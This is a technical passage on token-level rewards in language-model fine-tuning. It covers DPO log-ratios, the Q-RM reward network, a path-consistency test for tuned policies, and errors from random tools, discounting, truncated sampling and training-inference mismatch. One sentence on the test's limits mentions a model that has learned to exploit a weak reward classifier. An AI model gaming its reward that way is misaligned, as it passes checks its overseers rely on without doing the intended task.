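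Qiu and colleagues compared six scores on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and this one had the highest win rate. They cite earlier work showing that the first few tokens often indicate whether a response will be safe. The result also suggests that the DPO model's log-ratios are poor estimates of value differences, because if they were exact, there would be little reason to prefer old values to the current one.

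With GPT-4 as the judge, TreeBoN beat best-of-128 in roughly 60–65% of comparisons on four datasets, each with 100 prompts and three runs. It still won 55% with 8 beginnings instead of 128, which takes about 6% of the computation. The standard error for 100 comparisons is about five points, and repeated runs reduce it only somewhat, so the smaller version may be no better than best-of-128, but even then it would use far less computation. On GSM8K, TreeBoN solved up to 9% more problems.

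The setup favored implicit rewards. The DPO model was trained on preferences generated by the same reward model used for the final selection, so its log-ratios were likely to agree with the final scores.

### A separate network for token credit

In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) raise two objections to reading token rewards from a DPO model. First, a model can be confident and wrong, so a high probability need not mean a high reward. Second, dividing by the reference probability can produce extreme values. In an example from GSM8K, the DPO model gave large rewards to line breaks in both the correct and the incorrect solution, but not to important amounts such as "$7" and "$133".

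The first objection applies less directly than it seems, because a token scores well only if tuning made it more likely. A token with high probability under both models has a log-ratio near zero. The line breaks show a different problem, because DPO changes the model's formatting along with its reasoning, and the log-ratio includes both. The log-ratio accurately measures how the policy changed, but a change in layout may have no bearing on whether the solution is correct.

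Chen and colleagues train a separate network, Q-RM, that reads a prefix together with one candidate token and outputs a number Z(s,a). For a preferred response of N tokens and a rejected one of M tokens, Q-RM models the probability of the preference as

$$\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\frac1N\sum_t Z(s^w_t,y^w_t)-\frac1M\sum_t Z(s^l_t,y^l_t)\Big]-\gamma\Big)$$

with γ a constant, for example 2. The derivation starts from the soft Bellman equations and treats Z as the logits of an optimal policy. At each position, the log-probability of a token is its logit minus the log-sum-exp of all the logits, and computing that second term would mean running the network on the entire vocabulary. Chen and colleagues write it as the largest logit plus a remainder, show that the remainder is at most the policy's entropy, and drop it on the assumption that the optimal policy is nearly deterministic. They then absorb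 the largest logits into γ.

The last step loses much of the connection to soft Q-values. The largest logit varies from prefix to prefix, and subtracting it makes the comparison independent of the free constant. Once γ replaces the largest logit, adding a constant to every Z at one prefix changes the predicted preference, although it leaves the policy defined by Z unchanged. The result is an ordinary preference model that scores a response by the average of its token scores. Averaging also prevents V(x) from canceling when the two responses have different lengths, and γ has to account for the resulting difference too.

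Q-RM can still provide useful training signals. Chen and colleagues standardized its scores and used them as token-level rewards for PPO and for REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method. With Llama 3 70B as the reward network and Llama 3.2 3B as the policy, average accuracy on mathematics was 5.85 points higher with PPO and 4.70 points higher with REINFORCE than when using a reward model that scores only complete answers. Compared with another token-level reward model, the gains were 4.56 and 5.73 points, respectively. On GSM8K, training with Q-RM took one-twelfth as many steps to converge as training with the model that scores only complete answers.

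Many kinds of intermediate feedback can speed up training, so these gains do not show that Z equals a soft Q-value. They do suggest that the usual test of a reward model, how often it picks the preferred response from a pair, does not fully predict how good the trained policy will be. The model that scored only complete answers could be better than Q-RM on this test, yet the policies trained with it were consistently worse.

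## Checking the result, and where the decomposition stops holding

A tuned model can score well on its tests and still be far from the tilted target. Path consistency gives a direct check that needs neither the soft values nor the normalizing constant. For a response y, compute

$$C(y)=R(x,y)-\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

At the exact optimum, C(y) equals V(x) for every response to the prompt. For any other policy,

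$$C(y)=V(x)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

so C is too high for responses that the model produces too rarely and too low for those it produces too often.

### Running the test

To check the result, one can score several responses to the same prompt with the reward function and both models, and compare the values of C. The sum includes the end-of-sequence token but not the prompt or padding. Values of C are comparable only within a prompt, because V(x) differs between prompts. The responses can come from any source, because the equation holds for every text.

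In the two-token example, the test gives these results for the exact policy and for the one that used expected reward at the first token:

| Response | Reward | Summed log-ratio, exact policy | C | Summed log-ratio, expected-reward policy | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | −0.237 | 1.237 | 0.095 | 0.905 |
| AB | 1 | −0.237 | 1.237 | 0.095 | 0.905 |
| BA | 0 | −1.237 | 1.237 | −2.355 | 2.355 |
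| BB | 4 | 2.763 | 1.237 | 1.645 | 2.355 |

Under the expected-reward policy, responses that start with the same token have the same value of C, so the second-token probabilities are correct in both branches and the error is in the first-token probabilities. The values of C differ by 1.450 between the branches, so multiplying the odds of B by e^1.450, about 4.3, corrects its probability from 0.121 to 0.369. In longer texts, one can locate an error the same way, by generating several endings from a shared prefix and checking whether their values of C agree.

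The average of C over the model's own responses is the objective J, which is 1.080 for the faulty policy. For small errors, J falls short of its maximum by about the variance of C over those same responses divided by 2β. Here the formula gives 0.11, and the true shortfall is 0.16. Zhang uses the variance of C over the reference model's responses as a training loss and proves that this loss is zero only at the tilted target, provided that the model can represent the target.

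The spread of C has to be judged relative to β. At β = 0.1, a difference of 0.1 in C means that the ratio of two responses' probabilities is wrong by a factor of e, so the test is strict. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the target's summed log-ratio is 10 nats higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. If a model's gap is only 3 nats, its values of C for correct and wrong answers differ by 0.7.

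A plot of the summed log-ratio against reward helps interpret such a failure. At the optimum, the points for one prompt lie on a straight line with slope 1/β. If all responses lie on a line with a different slope, 1/β′, the model is the exact optimum for β′, so training tilted the distribution too little or too much. Scatter around the line means that the model's probabilities shifted toward some responses for reasons unrelated to reward.

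### Errors that leave C constant

Equal values of C on a sample don't show that C is the same for responses outside it. Suppose a model gives BB its reference probability of 0.02 and divides the remaining 0.98 among the other three responses in the correct proportions. C is then 0.877 for AA, AB and BA, and 4 for BB. Thirty samples from this model have about a 55% chance of containing no BB, in which case the test finds no error, even though the model produces the response with the highest reward only 2% of the time.

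Zhang works out what such incomplete data can determine. If V(x) is known, the probabilities of the observed responses are known, and so is that of a single missing response, since the total must be 1. If V(x) must be estimated from the same responses, the data fix only the ratios between the observed probabilities, so even one missing response leaves the policy undetermined. An independent estimate of V(x), such as the bounds from sequential Monte Carlo, would show that 0.877 is too low. Adding responses from other models or human writers also helps, especially responses with high rewards.

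The test also takes the reward as given. A model that has converged exactly to the tilted distribution for a faulty reward still passes, including one that has learned to exploit a weak classifier. As in the derivation, a noisy judge's scores for each response have to be averaged before the test.

### Random tool outputs

With random tools, C can vary even when the policy is optimal. Zhang gives a minimal example in which a model's only action calls a tool that succeeds half the time. The reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and β is 1. Only one policy is possible, so there is no KL penalty and the value is 0.5. The tilted distribution over complete episodes gives success a probability of e/(1 + e) = 0.731, which no policy can achieve because the model doesn't control the tool. The soft value formula gives log((1 + e)/2) = 0.620. The log-ratio is zero in both outcomes, so C is 1 after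 success and 0 after failure.

The corrected recursion takes an ordinary average over whatever the model does not control:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V(s')\big],\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\rm ref}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

Here P is the distribution of the next state s′, which includes the tool's output. The formula for the optimal policy in terms of Q and V is unchanged. The exponential average applies only to the model's own choices, because the model can change only the probabilities of those choices.

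The old recursion makes a model favor gambles. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to call a safe tool that always earns 0.6 or the risky tool above. At β = 0.1, the old recursion gives the risky tool a value of 0.931 and a probability of 0.965. The correct figures are 0.5 and 0.269. As β approaches zero, the value the old recursion gives each tool approaches the reward of that tool's best possible outcome.

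This affects any estimator that averages exp(R/β) over completed episodes, because some of the variation in reward comes from the tools. *Q♯* explicitly assumes deterministic transitions, and *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) lists a deterministic environment and no discounting among its conditions.

A network can in principle learn the corrected values. Because Q is now an ordinary average, Zhang notes that the soft value of a single observed next state is an unbiased label for it. He sketches a value network trained on such labels, but leaves its convergence and learning values in random environments to future work. His KLPO method avoids the problem by using ordinary expected rewards, which remain valid when tools behave randomly but lead to its own local target.

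Published work on agents uses both soft and ordinary values. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which studies web agents, uses the corrected recursion in its theory, averaging the next soft value over the environment's transitions. *RTPO* (2026) also averages over the next state, but it treats each turn as one action and uses ordinary values, which don't include a KL penalty. Putting those values into the soft policy formula would repeat the expected-reward shortcut.

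Some tools cause no trouble. A calculator, for example, returns the same output for the same input, so the text still determines the next state and C should still be constant. The log-ratio must still exclude the tool's output. *Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which tool outputs influence later tokens but add no likelihood terms of their own.

With random tools, an averaged version of the test still works. From one prefix, we try each available action, let the tuned model finish many episodes after each one, and average the reward minus β times the log-ratios from that prefix onward. At the optimum, the average equals V(s) for every action. With the safe and risky tools at β = 1, the optimal policy gives 0.551 for the safe tool and values of 1.051 and 0.051 for the risky tool, which also average 0.551. Unlike the test for plain text, this version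 requires continuations from the tuned model.

### Discounting

With a discount factor γ below 1, an unfinished continuation is worth γV(sa) instead of V(sa), so the intermediate values no longer cancel. In the two-token example with γ = 0.9, the discounted policy starts with B with probability 0.349 instead of 0.369. Its C is 1.207 for responses that start with A and 1.292 for those that start with B, even though the policy is optimal for the discounted objective.

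Discounting the terms of the test restores the cancellation. For a response of T tokens whose reward arrives with the last one, the constant quantity is

$$\gamma^{T-1}R(x,y)-\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

which is 1.107 for all four responses. This makes it possible to tell whether a policy solves the discounted problem or the original one.

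Brown and colleagues prove that discounting makes repeated updates with their soft Bellman operator converge for a fixed policy, because each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Text of bounded length doesn't need this guarantee, but discounting is still common enough in agent training to check for. *RTPO* discounts between turns, and *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) computes its advantages from discounted returns.

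### Truncated sampling

Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. In the two-token example with p = 0.9, it keeps both tokens at the prompt and after A, but only A after B. This gives BB, the response with a reward of 4, a reference probability of zero. The tilted target computed from this truncated reference has an expected reward of 0.92, compared with 1.90 for the original target.

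A second error occurs if the program samples with truncation but computes log-ratios from the full distribution. For the policy that is optimal under the truncated reference, C is then 0.865 for AA and AB but 0.759 for BA. The difference is log(1/0.9), because truncation raised the probability of A after B from 0.9 to 1 but the log-ratio still uses 0.9. At p = 0.95, the error can reach 0.05 nats per token, or about 26 nats over 500 tokens.

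*Stale but Stable* (2026) describes two remedies. The training program can record which tokens the sampler kept and apply the same mask in its own softmax, or the sampler can stop truncating. The paper's experiments use the second. Replaying the mask makes the log-ratios consistent, but the sampler still can't produce the discarded responses.

### Temperature and numerical mismatch

Changing the temperature after training also moves the model off the target. If we sample the exact two-token policy at temperature 0.5, C becomes 1.07 for AA and AB, 3.28 for BA and 1.48 for BB. BA and BB now differ even though they share a first token, so the second token has an error too. Changing the temperature on the reference side has a similar effect. Zhang therefore recommends logging the probabilities the sampler actually used, including the effects of temperature and truncation.

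Even with identical settings, two programs can compute different probabilities from the same weights. Training systems usually generate text with a fast inference engine, such as vLLM, and compute gradients with separate software. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the differences to numerical precision, the order of additions and the low-level code that performs each operation. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, because a small numerical difference can change which subnetworks are used.

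Small errors matter because the test sums them over every token in the response. *Stale but Stable* reports a KL divergence between trainer and sampler on the order of 0.001 with truncation disabled. If the unit is nats per token, the divergence adds up to about 1 nat over a 1,000-token response. At β = 0.1 this shifts C by about 0.1, and by more in longer responses, so C varies with length even at the optimum.

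Computing both log-probabilities with the same software largely removes this error, but the test then checks the trainer's version of the model rather than the one users get. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) calls this difference a deployment gap, meaning that weights optimal in the training software may not be optimal in the inference engine. Reweighting the training data can correct the gradient but cannot close this gap.

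*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect of numerical mismatch by building an inference engine whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, training with ordinary vLLM began to degrade after step 280, and the reward on training problems fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With the matching engine, it rose to 0.753. This is strong evidence that the mismatch alone can ruin a run. In another experiment, where the trainer recomputed the old probabilities itself, the KL estimates stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. C would also fail to detect the mismatch if all its log-probabilities came from the trainer.

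The sampler may also be using old weights. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate this cause from numerical differences by recomputing the log-probability in the training software with the sampler's weights. The gap between the sampler's log-probability and the recomputed one is numerical, and the gap between the recomputed one and the current model's comes from training updates. The numerical gap stayed roughly constant during training, while the other grew.

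Which remedy works depends on why the sampler differs from the model being trained. Li and colleagues trained a small model on an arithmetic puzzle using score centering, which subtracts the sampler's average gradient at each prefix. Accuracy reached 46.5% with a sampler that used low-precision numbers, the same as with a matched sampler, but only 12.2% with a sampler that kept its initial weights. They also warn that converting tokens to text and back can produce a different token sequence, so a program should score the recorded token IDs, not the decoded text.

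### Length normalization

Programs often divide by response length to keep long responses from dominating training. Zhang shows that the effect depends on where the division happens. Dividing the summed log-ratio by the length T inside the equation changes the target to

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(T(y)\,(R(x,y)-c)/\beta\big)$$

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to 1. Length now multiplies the tilt, so long responses gain more than short ones when their reward is above c and lose more when it is below.

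Suppose the reference model gives probability 0.25 to a correct answer of 10 tokens, 0.25 to a correct answer of 100 tokens and 0.5 to a wrong answer of 10 tokens. Correct answers earn 1 and β is 1. The tilted target gives each correct answer probability 0.366. The length-normalized equation gives the short one 0.278 and the long one 0.722, although they have the same reward and the same reference probability. Their values of C differ by 0.95, which shows the bias toward length.

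Dividing each response's squared error by the response's length is safer. For a whole-response loss, any fixed positive weight outside the square leaves the tilted target unchanged if the model can represent it. The weights still affect which errors a limited model corrects first, since an error in a 100-token response counts ten times as much as an equal error in a 1,000-token response. If the program estimates V(x) by averaging C over a group of responses, Zhang's derivation requires the same weights in that average.
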